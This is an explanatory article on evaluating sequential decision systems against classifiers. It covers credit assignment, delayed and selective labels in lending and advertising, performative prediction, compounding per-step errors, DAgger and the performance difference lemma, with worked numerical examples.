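# Why classifier errors show at once and bad sequential decisions show late, and how to detect and trace them

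## Single decisions and sequences of decisions

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as emails into spam or not spam, or photographs of moles into benign or malignant. A sequential decision system chooses one action after another, and each action changes the situation in which it makes the next choice. Examples include an AI agent working through a software task, a self-driving car, and a treatment policy that adjusts a patient's drugs from week to week. Anyone who has the correct label can check a classifier's answer immediately, but a bad action in a sequence can look ordinary until the whole task fails. By then, dozens of other actions could also have caused the failure.

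### Scoring a classifier

To test a classifier, a developer needs an input, the classifier's prediction for that input, and a label, the correct category according to a source the developer trusts (for the mole, a biopsy). A loss function measures how far the prediction is from the label. The simplest is the zero-one loss, which is 0 when the two match and 1 when they don't. Its average over a set of test inputs is the error rate, so a spam filter that misfiles 30 of 1,000 messages has an error rate of 3%.

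Many classifiers output probabilities rather than bare categories, and developers often score these with the logarithmic loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct category. If a filter gave the correct category a probability of 95%, the loss for that message is about 0.05, compared with about 3.0, nearly sixty times as much, if it gave 5%. A confident mistake therefore adds far more to the total loss than a hesitant one.

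The label serves three purposes here, which people who work only with classifiers rarely have reason to distinguish. It shows whether the decision was right. It also gives the right answer, so whoever repairs the filter knows which folder message 412 belonged in. Finally, it lets the developer score each decision independently, so message 412 counts as an error however the filter handled the messages before and after it. The developer can open each of the 30 messages the filter got wrong. A label that arrives late, as when a bank waits a year to learn whether a borrower defaults, still serves all three purposes.

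### Steps, runs and values

Most of the vocabulary for sequences comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. A step is one decision in a sequence, together with what the environment returns. For example, an agent types a command and the computer prints a reply. A run is the sequence of steps from start to outcome (research papers mostly say "trajectory" or "episode"). The policy is the rule or model that chooses an action in each situation. It may involve chance, so the same situation usually leads to one action but occasionally to another. The outcome is the final result on which someone scores the run, often just pass or fail.

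*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines the value of a situation as the sum of rewards that the policy can expect from there to the end of the run, with an optional discount on later rewards. If the only reward is 1 for success or 0 for failure at the end, and there is no discount, value is the probability that the run succeeds if the policy carries on from that point.

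The survey also defines an action value: the expected result of taking one particular action now and following the policy afterwards. Subtract the value from the action value and what remains is the advantage, which measures how much better or worse an action makes the expected outcome than the policy's average choice at that point. Write v(s) for the value of situation s, q(s, a) for the action value of action a in that situation, and π(a | s) for the probability that the policy picks a there. Then:

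v(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) × q(s, a)

advantage(s, a) = q(s, a) − v(s)

Because advantages are measured against the policy's own average, they add up to zero at any point when weighted by how often the policy takes each action there.

Pignatelli and colleagues use a toy problem in which an agent has two actions available in each state. It earns a reward of 1 if it reaches a particular square and 0 otherwise, and its first action alone decides which. Suppose the policy chooses between the two actions with equal probability in every state. The value at the start is 0.5, the right first action has an advantage of +0.5 and the wrong one −0.5. After that, the value is either 1 or 0, and every later action has an advantage of zero. The result arrives at the end, right after an action that didn't affect it, so blaming the last action before a failure would always be wrong.

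A harmful action can even look like a good one. In *On the Characteristics of Sequential Decision Problems*, Barreto, Augusto and Barbosa give the example of a chess move that captures a piece but exposes the player's own king, which eventually loses the game. The player can see the captured piece but not the move's negative advantage. After the checkmate, the player doesn't know which moves were responsible for the defeat.

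### One choice in 600 runs

Suppose a coding agent has to choose between two versions of a software library, A and B, early in a task. Runs succeed 90% of the time when it picks A and 30% of the time when it picks B. Later events also affect whether a run succeeds. Both versions install cleanly and print the same output, so nothing visible differs immediately after the step. The agent picks A five times in six.

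The value at this point is 5/6 × 0.9 + 1/6 × 0.3 = 0.75 + 0.05 = 0.8. The advantage of A is therefore 0.9 − 0.8 = +0.1, and the advantage of B is 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, which makes B a serious mistake.

Now let the agent attempt the task 600 times. On average the results look like this:

| Choice | Runs that succeed | Runs that fail | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| B | 30 | 70 | 100 |
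| Either | 480 | 120 | 600 |

Of the 600 runs, 120 (20%) fail, which matches 1 minus the value. The agent took B in only 70 of the failed runs (58%) and made the good choice in the other 50 (42%). It also took B in 30 of the 480 successful runs (about 6%), which someone who reads only the failures will miss. For a spam filter, the corresponding figures are 100% and 0%, because every answer marked wrong contains the mistake and no answer marked right does.

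Even 58% overstates the share of failures that B caused, because about 10 of those 100 runs would also have failed if the agent had picked A. A perfect repair of this step would therefore prevent about 60 of the 120 failures, not all 70 that occurred in runs containing B.

An analyst who has the table can see that B is the worse choice, because it succeeds 30% of the time and A succeeds 90%. But making the table takes hundreds of runs through the same situation, a record of the choice in each, and the idea of sorting the runs by this choice instead of one of the many others. With 12 runs, the agent would take B about twice, and the chance that both of those runs fail is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. About one of the ten runs with A would fail as well, so nobody could conclude much from the results. An agent with varied work may never face exactly the same choice twice, and a long run contains many such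 choices, whose small error rates add up.

### What the outcome leaves out

Of the three things a label supplies, the most obvious loss is the assessment of each single decision. A failed outcome shows only that the run as a whole went wrong, and in the example 50 runs failed even though the agent chose well at the library step. *Reinforcement Learning*, an undated University of Wisconsin page, explains that a label gives feedback after each action, whereas a reinforcement signal reflects how the entire system performed over a series of actions and assigns no credit or blame to any one of them.

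How much this matters depends on how informative the outcome is. Barreto and colleagues discuss evolutionary methods, which score whole policies instead of individual decisions, keep the most successful and combine them. Several research groups had reported that such methods far outperformed reinforcement learning at balancing a pole on a moving cart. In that task, even a failed attempt has an informative score, which is how long the pole stayed up. The result was reversed on the Acrobot task, in which a simulated gymnast must swing its feet above a high bar. An evolutionary method found no policy that worked, while reinforcement learning, which evaluates individual decisions, solved the problem easily. Barreto and colleagues suggest that the evolutionary search had no information to guide it, because policies that never reach the goal all look equally bad. This explanation is plausible,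 since identical scores can't show which run came closest, but two tasks are weak evidence for a general rule.

Outcomes also don't identify the correct action. A failure after B doesn't show that A was available or that it was better. Even after A succeeds, some option C that the agent never tried might have succeeded 99% of the time. Researchers in reinforcement learning distinguish evaluative feedback, which grades the action the system took, from instructive feedback, which identifies the correct action whatever the system did. Labels are instructive, while outcomes are evaluative at best and grade many actions at once.

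The independence of the score is the hardest of the three to recover. If the developers knew every action value exactly, they would again have a verdict on each step (its advantage) and a right answer (the action with the highest action value). But both would still depend on what the policy does at other steps. Suppose an update trains the agent to check the library version later in the task and swap it if necessary, so that runs with B now also succeed 90% of the time. The value at the original step rises to 0.9, and the advantage of B rises from −0.5 to 0. B is then no longer a mistake, although neither B nor the situation in which the agent chooses it has changed.

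The advantage changes even when the rest of the run stays the same. If the agent picks A and B equally often and the original success rates hold, the value falls to 0.6 and the advantage of A rises from +0.1 to +0.3, although runs with A succeed as often as before. The gap between the two actions' success rates stays at 0.6 in this case, so it is the safer number to quote while developers are still adjusting how often the agent chooses each action. The correct label for message 412, by contrast, is the same whichever filter reads it.

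### The name "credit assignment"

The computer scientist Marvin Minsky described this difficulty in 1961 and called it the credit-assignment problem. He was thinking of programs that play chess or checkers. The game ends in a clear win or loss, but "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions" (quoted in Pignatelli et al.), and a learning program has to divide the credit among them.

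Minsky thought that credit for a success could be divided equally among the decisions behind it only in special cases, where the decisions are close to independent of one another. His example was a program by a researcher named Friedberg that was meant to learn to write other programs. It generated 64 instructions at random, ran them, and after each success made every one of those instructions more likely to appear again in the same place. The program did learn to solve some extremely simple problems, but it took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky attributed this partly to a search that moved in steps too small to make progress. He also thought that rewarding instructions one by one was unlikely to work well, because a program's success depends on groups of instructions that function together.

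Arthur Samuel's checkers program, from the same period, corrected itself at each move, before the game had ended. It compared its direct estimate of the position with a second estimate, obtained by looking several moves ahead, and used the difference to make the correction. The second estimate served as something like a label at every step, but it was only as good as the program's look-ahead.

Richard Sutton's doctoral thesis, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (University of Massachusetts, 1984), examines at length the version of the problem that unfolds over time. One system he explored learned to balance a pole on a cart. Its only outside feedback was a failure signal when the pole tipped too far or the cart hit the end of its track. One component chose the pushes. Another, the critic, learned from these rare signals to evaluate the situation from moment to moment,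 so the first component could get feedback before the pole fell.

Agogino's *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems* distinguishes two problems. The temporal problem is to work out what a particular action contributed to the quality of the full sequence. The structural problem is to work out what a particular agent contributed to a task that several agents share. Both arise when a team of AI agents fails.

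Researchers still have no agreed formula for credit. In their survey, Pignatelli and colleagues collect half a dozen paraphrases of Minsky's question from later papers, which all express roughly the same informal idea, but they give no definitive answer on how to define credit mathematically. Researchers usually use action values, and the advantages derived from them, as a proxy for an action's influence on the outcome, but Pignatelli and colleagues treat these as one family of measures among several.

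## When each decision can be judged

Minsky's problem arises when one result has to serve for many decisions. Some classifiers are almost as hard to mark, though, and some sequences are easy. A bank's loan classifier may wait two years for a label or never get one, while a program that solves a puzzle can sometimes learn after every move whether the move was right. The words "classifier" and "agent" therefore tell an evaluator less than the answers to three questions about each kind of decision the system makes:

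- When does a verdict on the decision arrive?
- Do all decisions get a verdict, or only some?
- Does the decision change what the system sees later?

A verdict here is any trustworthy judgement of a single decision, such as a label, an error message or a missed loan payment. Different decisions in the same system may get their verdicts at different times. If a coding agent mistypes a command, the computer usually rejects it within seconds, but if the agent picks the wrong library version, nothing may look wrong until the run ends.

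Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, write the conditions for having a label as a product of two factors. If a system makes decision k at time k, and the label takes Δₖ to arrive, then at time t:

label available = [k + Δₖ ≤ t] × Aₖ

The bracket equals 1 once the label has had time to arrive, and 0 before that. Aₖ is 1 if anyone ever supplies a label for this decision, and 0 otherwise. The evaluator's records show the same blank whether the label is still to come or will never come, but waiting will fill it only if Aₖ is 1.

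### Labels that come late

Credit is the standard example of a label that arrives late. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives a delay of 12 to 36 months for loan defaults and 30 to 180 days for fraud. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) gives months to years for insurance claims and sometimes years for clinical predictions, but only several days for most card transactions. The two fraud figures differ widely, perhaps because a customer can report a strange charge within days while the dispute takes months. An evaluator should measure the delay in their own system instead of relying on a published figure.

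The system keeps making decisions in the meantime. A lender that grants 1,000 loans a month and waits 24 months for each result will have made 24,000 loans before it can judge the first batch.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows how delayed labels affect an alarm. It simulates a classifier that predicts whether patients will seek mental-health treatment, and whose performance degrades over 20 time steps. The alarm goes off when precision, the share of positive predictions that are right, falls more than 5% below its starting level. With instant labels, it went off soon after the decline began. With a week's delay it lagged by several steps, and with a month's delay it never went off. This was largely because the simulation was short. A month was 18 of the 20 steps, so few labels had time to arrive. But the same problem affects any real model that its developers replace before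 its labels arrive.

Advertising has shorter delays and far more data. The label is whether someone who saw or clicked an ad then bought something, which advertisers call a conversion. In a dataset from the advertising company Criteo with a 12-day limit, *MTL-MHOL* (2026) reports that 23.1% of conversions took between one and four days, 18.7% took between four and eight, and 12.6% took longer. A developer who labelled every ad on day one would therefore have marked more than half of the buyers as non-buyers.

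A low early figure is also ambiguous. If 2% of clicks have led to a purchase after one day, the final rate could be 4% with half the purchases still to come, or 2.5% with a fifth still to come. Waiting would show which, but campaigns and customers change in the meantime. *TWICE* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses recent clicks to estimate how likely a purchase is and newly arrived purchases to estimate how long purchases take. The paper tests it on 15.6 million Criteo clicks and scores each model by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random buyer above a random non-buyer. A model that used only the early labels scored 0.8353, and one given the final labels in advance, which is impossible in practice, scored 0.8426. The new method scored 0.8413, recovering about four-fifths of the gap. Late labels are manageable here because every click gets its label within 30 days.

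Delayed labels are harder to handle when good and bad results arrive at different speeds. A borrower can default in the third month, but full repayment is certain only when the loan ends, so the loans with known results will include too many defaults. Prati and de Faria point out that an estimate from the labels received so far is only out of date if the delay is unrelated to the label or the model's decision, but biased if it is related. They fill in the missing labels with the model's own probabilities, adjusted to match the labels that have arrived, so a loan with a 90% chance of repayment counts as 0.9 of a repaid loan until its result is known. In their tests on real data, this recovered recall (the share of actual positives that the model finds) in some settings but only partly corrected precision. When the delay depends on the label, the adjustment has the same bias.

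### Labels that never come

A bank that refuses an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, because the decision determines which cases get labels. It also affects courts, which see whether a defendant reoffends on bail only if they grant bail, and hospitals, which get a definitive diagnosis only for the patients they test.

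Suppose a bank gains 0.2 units of profit on each repaid loan and loses 0.8 on each default. It breaks even when the chance of repayment is 80%, so it lends to anyone whose estimated chance is at least that high. Its model is wrong about two kinds of applicant:

| Applicants | Estimated chance of repayment | True chance | Bank's decision | What the bank learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop owners | 85% | 75% | Lends | Defaults are too frequent |
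| Recent graduates | 70% | 90% | Refuses | Nothing |

The bank loses an average of 0.05 on each loan to a shop owner, but the defaults soon reveal the mistake. It also gives up an average profit of 0.10 on each graduate it refuses, and no record will ever show this. Retraining therefore corrects the estimates that were too generous but not the ones that were too strict, and another million loans to shop owners would provide no data about graduates.

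*Improving Consequential Decision Making under Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) proves a general version of this. It considers a fixed rule, such as a threshold, that always gives the same answer to the same applicant. If that rule differs from the best possible rule for a nonzero share of applicants, then under mild conditions, whichever new rule looks most profitable on the old rule's records will earn less than the best rule. The paper also proves that a lender who keeps retraining threshold rules on such records may never reach the best one.

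A model that extrapolates from accepted applicants to refused ones may be badly wrong. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a small example in which every applicant would repay. Nine in ten have a feature value of −1 and the rest have +1. The model multiplies this value by a single weight, which can't be negative, and the lender accepts anyone who scores at least zero. With any positive weight, the lender refuses 90% of the applicants. It sees outcomes only for the other 10%, who all repay, so all the decisions it can check are correct. Retraining on these outcomes then raises the weight to the highest value allowed. With everyone's labels, retraining would have set the weight to zero, and the lender would have accepted everybody.

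The bank can fix this by accepting some applicants whom the rule would refuse. If it lends to each graduate with a probability of 5%, it accepts about 500 of 10,000 graduates, and about 450 of them repay. Each accepted graduate had a 1-in-20 chance of selection, so the bank counts each one 20 times, which gives an estimated 9,000 repayments out of 10,000. The resulting unbiased estimate is that lending to all graduates would earn 0.10 per applicant.

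Kilbertus and colleagues show that this works for any policy that gives every kind of applicant some chance of acceptance, so the bank doesn't have to decide by coin flip. But if graduates really had repaid only 60% of the time, those 500 loans would have cost the bank about 100 units. Lowering the chance of acceptance reduces this loss but makes the estimate noisier. At 1%, the bank makes about 100 loans and counts each one 100 times, so a few unlucky defaults can swing the estimate. The bank can keep accepting its safest applicants every time and randomise only among those it would otherwise refuse. A court has less freedom, because releasing defendants at random puts other people at risk.

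In synthetic tests, Kilbertus and colleagues found cases where threshold rules failed to learn from their own results and partly randomised policies earned more. On real data, the two kinds of policy sometimes earned about the same, but the threshold rules were more likely to perpetuate discrimination against the minority group. In *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023) describe how a model can refuse a whole group so persistently that its members never enter the training data. Besides random acceptance, they consider recourse, which gives refused applicants a way to change the decision and can also produce labels the bank would otherwise never see.

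An evaluator who only wants to measure a system can do the equivalent with a random audit. Prati and de Faria analyse a lender that observes outcomes for every approved applicant and a random share of those its model rejects, which lets it test its estimates for the rejected group. If the lender observes no rejected applicants, it can still fill in their missing outcomes with the model's probabilities, but it cannot check them.

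### Correct labels that miss the harm

Labels can arrive promptly for every case and be correct, yet still leave out harm the decisions caused. This happens when predictions change the people or events they are about, which machine-learning researchers call performative prediction.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace this concern, which predates the field, to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. He argued that an authoritative economic forecast would change the activity it predicted and so invalidate itself. Later scholars replied that some forecast will in principle match the outcome it causes, as long as outcomes vary continuously with the forecast. A forecast of a traffic jam can turn out wrong because drivers who see it avoid the road. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) also covers the opposite case, the self-fulfilling prophecy.

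Self-fulfilling predictions are harder to evaluate because they help cause the outcomes they are scored against. Suppose a lender judges a borrower risky and charges a higher interest rate, and the extra payments push the borrower into default. The label then confirms the prediction. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that one can always efficiently find accurate predictions of social events, however the predictions influence the data. He also shows that such predictions are often undesirable, so high accuracy alone doesn't mean that a system is doing good.

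*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models how a loan changes the borrower's credit score. Repayment raises the score and default lowers it. Say the changes are +50 and −150 points. A loan then raises the score on average only if the chance of repayment is above 75%. Say the bank earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default. It then lends only when the chance of repayment is above 80%, so every loan it makes also raises the borrower's score on average.

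Now suppose a fairness rule requires the bank to lend to two groups at the same rate, and in the poorer group it can meet the target only by lending to people with a 60% chance of repayment. These borrowers lose an average of 30 points each (0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 150). If the bank makes enough such loans, the group's average score falls, even though the rule was meant to help the group. Liu and colleagues prove that equal lending rates can raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it, and so can a rule that equalises lending among people who would repay. In their model, a bank that maximises profit never lowers the average, under a mild assumption about costs. The result shows that whether a fairness rule raises or lowers the average score depends on quantities that repayment labels don't contain. It doesn't show that fairness rules usually do harm, because the model covers a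 single round of lending and assumes that refusal has no effect on the average score.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, find that when a lender judges itself by accuracy, gains after deployment can come from borrowers becoming less qualified. Suppose someone has a 60% chance of repaying a loan. A lender that weighs wrong approvals and wrong refusals equally approves the loan, with a 40% chance of being wrong. If the person defaults and their chance of repaying another loan drops to 10%, the lender refuses the next one, with only a 10% chance of being wrong. Its expected accuracy has risen because its earlier decision left the borrower worse off.

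To detect this, an evaluator needs to measure something besides the label, such as borrowers' scores a year later. A lender whose applicants reapply is in effect running a sequential policy, even if its software classifies one application at a time.

### Sequences with a verdict at every step

In some sequences, each action changes the next situation, but each action is checked before the next one begins. When an agent writes code, a compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions) rejects a line that breaks the language's rules, and a good unit test catches a function that returns the wrong number. A check that judges one step on its own merits is a step check. It covers only what it was designed to cover, so both library versions in the earlier example would pass a check that the software installs.

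The clearest demonstration so far is a 2025 experiment on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one, until the whole stack is on another peg. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves needed. According to Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), researchers at Apple found that reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 failed completely beyond about eight disks, which take 255 moves. Cognizant's AI lab and the University of Texas at Austin then built a system called MAKER that solved the puzzle with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

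MAKER made a fresh call to a language model for each move. The call received the overall strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the position after it. The strategy alternated between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it. Because this rule determines the right move in every position, the researchers could measure the model's error rate on a random sample of single moves before they paid for the full run.

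The error rate was around 1 in 1,000 for answers of ordinary length, so a system with no correction would make about a thousand mistakes over the whole puzzle. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) were wrong roughly 10% of the time, often because the model's reasoning had become confused and circular. MAKER therefore discarded any answer that ran past 750 tokens or had the wrong format, and asked the model again.

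MAKER put the remaining answers to a vote, collecting answers for each move until one led every other by three votes. If errors are independent and occur 1 time in 1,000, the chance that a wrong answer gets three votes ahead first is about one in a billion, so the chance of any mistake in the whole puzzle is about 0.1%. With a lead of two, the chance of choosing a wrong answer for a move would be about one in a million, and over more than a million moves, at least one mistake would be more likely than not.

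This method needs at least three calls per move, or more than 3.1 million in total. The researchers reduced the cost by using a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, which they estimated would save thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models they considered. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so the total cost grows only slightly faster than the number of moves. If each call had to make several moves, the cost would rise exponentially with the number of moves per call, because separate answers would rarely agree on a whole series of moves.

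The votes compared the model's answers with one another, and nobody supplied the correct move during the run, so the method depends on the model making different mistakes each time. It had difficulty at move 10,241, where the model gave two different wrong answers. In both, the model misread the list of disks on one peg, took the bottom disk for the top one, and put disk 13 on top of disk 2. The correct answer won after 18 votes, split among the three answers.

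MAKER used voting to reject wrong moves before passing the position on, so each call started from a correct position, as in the test on single moves. An error rate measured on isolated moves could therefore predict the result of a million-move run. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the experiment tested whether models can carry out a plan. They leave open how many important tasks can be split into steps this small. An agent choosing between two library versions has no rule that identifies the right one. Several copies of the model could vote, but they might all prefer the same wrong version.

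### Sorting six cases

The three questions have the same answers about verdicts for the spam filter and the Hanoi solver, although one is a classifier and the other a system of agents. Loan approval is formally classification, but it is closer to the treatment policy.

| Decision | When does a verdict arrive? | Which decisions get one? | Does it change later inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter sorts a labelled test message | At once | All | No |
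| Advertising model predicts a purchase after a click | Within 30 days | All clicks, but no ads that the system didn't show | Partly: it influences which ads people see |
| Bank approves or refuses a loan | After 12 to 36 months | Approved loans only | Yes: it changes borrowers' scores and the bank's future data |
| Hanoi solver moves a disk | At once | All | Yes: it sets the next position |
| Coding agent picks a library version | At the end of the run or later | None individually; the run gets one outcome | Yes: it affects the rest of the task |
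| Treatment policy adjusts a patient's drugs | After weeks to years | Rarely any individually; untried treatments get none | Yes: it changes the patient's condition at the next visit |

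## How small error rates add up over a run

The Hanoi solver needed voting because an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would have led to about a thousand mistakes over the full puzzle. Most systems that act in sequences can't use voting to make each step nearly perfect, so their evaluators have to work out how the per-step error rate affects a whole run. The effect can be negligible or ruinous, depending mostly on what happens after a mistake.

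### When every step must be right

Suppose a run has T steps, each step goes wrong with probability ε (epsilon), the mistakes are independent, and a single mistake makes the run fail. Then:

probability of success = (1 − ε)^T

If errors are independent and any one of them makes the run fail, a system with a 1% error rate per step completes a 100-step run with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37, so it fails in about 63% of runs. Over 1,000 steps, it would succeed about 4 times in 100,000. To succeed in 90% of its 100-step runs, it would need an error rate of about 0.1%.

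The formula's result depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. At a 1% error rate, a 100-step run averages one mistake. If every run contains exactly one mistake, every run fails, but if all the mistakes fall in 1% of the runs, with every step wrong, the other 99% succeed. Per-step accuracy is 99% in both cases, so you have to measure whole runs to find where a real system falls between them. Mistakes are likely to cluster somewhat whenever some tasks are much harder than others.

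### When the first mistake spoils the rest

Under the formula, a run with a mistake gets no credit for the steps before it. Suppose instead that the system loses one point for each wrong step. If the steps are separate decisions, like sorting 100 emails, a system with a 1% error rate loses 1 point on average. In a run, though, a mistake can take the system into situations it can't handle. In the extreme case, every step after the first mistake is wrong too.

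Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, work through this case. The first mistake falls on step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and the system then loses that step and all the later ones, which makes T − t + 1 points. Adding up over all the steps gives:

expected loss = Σₜ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) × (T − t + 1)

For 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, the loss is about 37 points, compared with 1 point for separate decisions. (It matches the 37% success rate above only because ε × T happens to equal 1 here.)

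| Steps | Error rate | Points lost if steps are separate | Runs with no mistake | Points lost if the first mistake spoils the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 90% | 4.9 |
| 200 | 0.1% | 0.2 | 82% | 18.8 |
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 37% | 37 |
| 200 | 1% | 2 | 13% | 114 |

At an error rate of 0.1%, doubling the length of a run from 100 to 200 steps roughly quadruples the loss. The longer run has twice as many chances for a first mistake, and that mistake spoils about twice as many steps on average. At 1%, the loss only triples, because a 200-step run can lose at most 200 points.

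### The quadratic bound

Much of the theory comes from imitation learning, in which a system learns by copying an expert, such as a human driver. In the simplest method, behaviour cloning, developers record each situation the expert met and the action they took, then train a classifier to predict the action from the situation. The classifier's error rate ε is the share of situations in the expert's runs where it picks a different action from the expert.

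Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the run's length. To see why, imagine the learner and the expert starting the same run side by side, with the same luck. Until they first disagree, they are in the same situations. The chance that they first disagree at step t is therefore no more than the learner's error rate at step t of the expert's runs. Over all T steps these chances add up to at most Tε. After a disagreement the learner can lose at most 1 point per step, or T points in all. So:

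learner's loss ≤ expert's loss + T²ε

For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the bound allows 10 extra points. The spoiled runs in the table lose about half that, because the first mistake comes on average about halfway through. At 1%, the bound allows 100 points, which is the whole run, so it gives no reassurance.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) includes an example showing that losses can grow this way. A program predicts each item in a sequence from the item before it. In training it receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own previous answer, so a mistake can lead to more mistakes later. With an error rate of 1%, the paper's formula gives about 29 expected mistakes in 100 items.

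### Asking the expert about the learner's own situations

An expert's runs contain few examples of getting out of trouble, because experts rarely get into it. A car that has learned from a good driver may never have seen the view from the edge of the road. Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, that collects the missing examples:

1. The expert performs the task, and the developers train a first policy on the recordings.
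2. This policy performs the task, and the expert gives the action they would have taken in each situation it reaches.
3. The developers add these answers to all the earlier data and train the next policy on everything.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the policy that performs best in validation.

The guarantee for such a policy replaces one factor of T in the quadratic bound with a number u. This is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. To derive it, start with a run that the expert controls throughout. Let the learner take the first step and the expert the rest, then let the learner take the first two steps, and so on. Each change replaces the expert with the learner at one step. It costs nothing if the two agree there, and at most u if they don't. After T changes the learner controls the whole run, so:

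learner's loss ≤ expert's loss + u × T × ε

If the expert can always limit the damage from a mistake to 3 points, an error rate of 1% over 100 steps lowers the score by at most 3 points on average. If some mistakes are irreversible, the damage from one mistake, u, can be as large as the number of steps, T, and the bound is again quadratic in T.

The error rate in this formula is measured on situations the learner reaches, whereas the one in the quadratic bound is measured on situations from the expert's runs. The same policy might disagree with the expert 1% of the time on the expert's route and 10% of the time on its own. DAgger supplies training data for those unfamiliar situations, but the policy must still be able to learn from it. Ross and colleagues tested the method on steering in the racing game Super Tux Kart and on playing Super Mario Bros., and it outperformed earlier approaches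 in both. It requires an expert who can answer questions throughout training, which may be expensive or impossible.

### Adding up what the mistakes cost

Replacing one policy with another step by step also leads to an exact formula, the performance difference lemma. Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, gives a short proof and credits the result to Kakade and Langford. The gap between a new policy's average result and an old policy's is the sum of the advantages of the new policy's actions, measured against the old policy, over the situations that the new policy visits. In symbols:

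J(new) − J(old) = Σₜ E_new[ A_old(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here J is a policy's average result, E_new is the average over runs of the new policy, and A_old(sₜ, aₜ) is the advantage of the action at step t under the old policy.

The proof is easiest to follow when the only reward comes at the end. Each advantage is then the average value of the next situation minus the value of the current one. When you add up the advantages along each run and average over runs, the values in between cancel, leaving the average final result minus the average value at the start, which is J(new) − J(old).

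In the library example, the old policy succeeded in 80% of runs, and versions A and B had advantages of +0.1 and −0.5. A new policy that always picks A raises the success rate by 0.1, to 90%. One that picks A and B equally often changes it by 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.2, to 60%. Both figures match the direct calculation. At the other steps, the new policy acts as the old one did, so the advantages there average zero and add nothing to the change.

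Langford and Zadrozny (2005), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning Performance to Classification Performance*, prove a version of the lemma that compares any policy with the best one, without assuming that steps are independent or that the system sees everything relevant. This matters for software agents, which see only a small part of the computer they work on.

It is easy to compute this sum over the situations the old policy reaches instead of those the new policy reaches. Suppose an agent always makes a backup and then deletes old files carefully, and a developer considers two changes. Skipping the backup has an advantage of +0.01, because it saves time and the old policy deletes carefully afterwards. Deleting quickly has an advantage of +0.02 in the old policy's runs, where a backup always exists. The new policy makes both changes, so it deletes quickly without a backup, and the advantage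 of doing that might be −0.30. The true change is then 0.01 − 0.30 = −0.29, not the gain of 0.03 that comes from adding the first two advantages.

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by letting the new rule choose only a small fraction of the actions, so the situations the policy meets stay close to the old ones. In their guarantee, the expected gain grows in proportion to this fraction, while the penalty for the shift in situations grows roughly with the square of the fraction. A small enough change is therefore safe if the new rule has a positive average advantage in the old policy's situations, but replacing the whole policy at once may make performance much worse.

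### Higher accuracy, worse policy

If the expert is the old policy and the learner the new one, the lemma gives the learner's shortfall as the total reward lost through its deviations from the expert. Per-step accuracy measures how often the learner deviates, but not how much reward each deviation loses.

*Focus of Attention in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Bulitko and Greiner, 2007) illustrates the difference with someone who buys a car to resell it. The buyer chooses the engine's condition, then the size, then the colour. A large white car with a good engine brings in the most, 1,030. The buyer might have to choose in any of seven situations, one for the engine, two for the size and four for the colour.

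| Policy | Choices | Accuracy over the seven situations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Good engine, large, white | 100% | 1,030 |
| Wrong only on the engine | Poor engine, large, white | 86% | 30 |
| Right only on the engine | Good engine, small, black | 14% | 1,000 |

The policy with 86% accuracy makes one mistake and loses 1,000. The policy with 14% accuracy makes two mistakes during its run, losing 20 on one and 10 on the other. An evaluator who ranked them by accuracy would choose the policy that earns 970 less.

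Li and colleagues also prove that a policy can agree with the best one in almost every situation and still lose nearly as much as their upper limit allows. In their construction, the policy errs in only one situation, but that situation has a huge reward and comes up almost all the time. Their accuracy figure counts each situation once, however often it occurs. An evaluator who measured accuracy over actual steps would notice the failure. The car example is more troubling because the policy with the poor engine also gets more of the steps in its own run right (two of three, against one of three).

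DAgger has the same weakness if it counts all disagreements equally. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, give the example of learning to drive near a cliff. Once a car has gone over the edge, the expert's choice is easy to predict because the expert always goes straight. A policy that drives off the cliff immediately could therefore agree with the expert at nearly every step.

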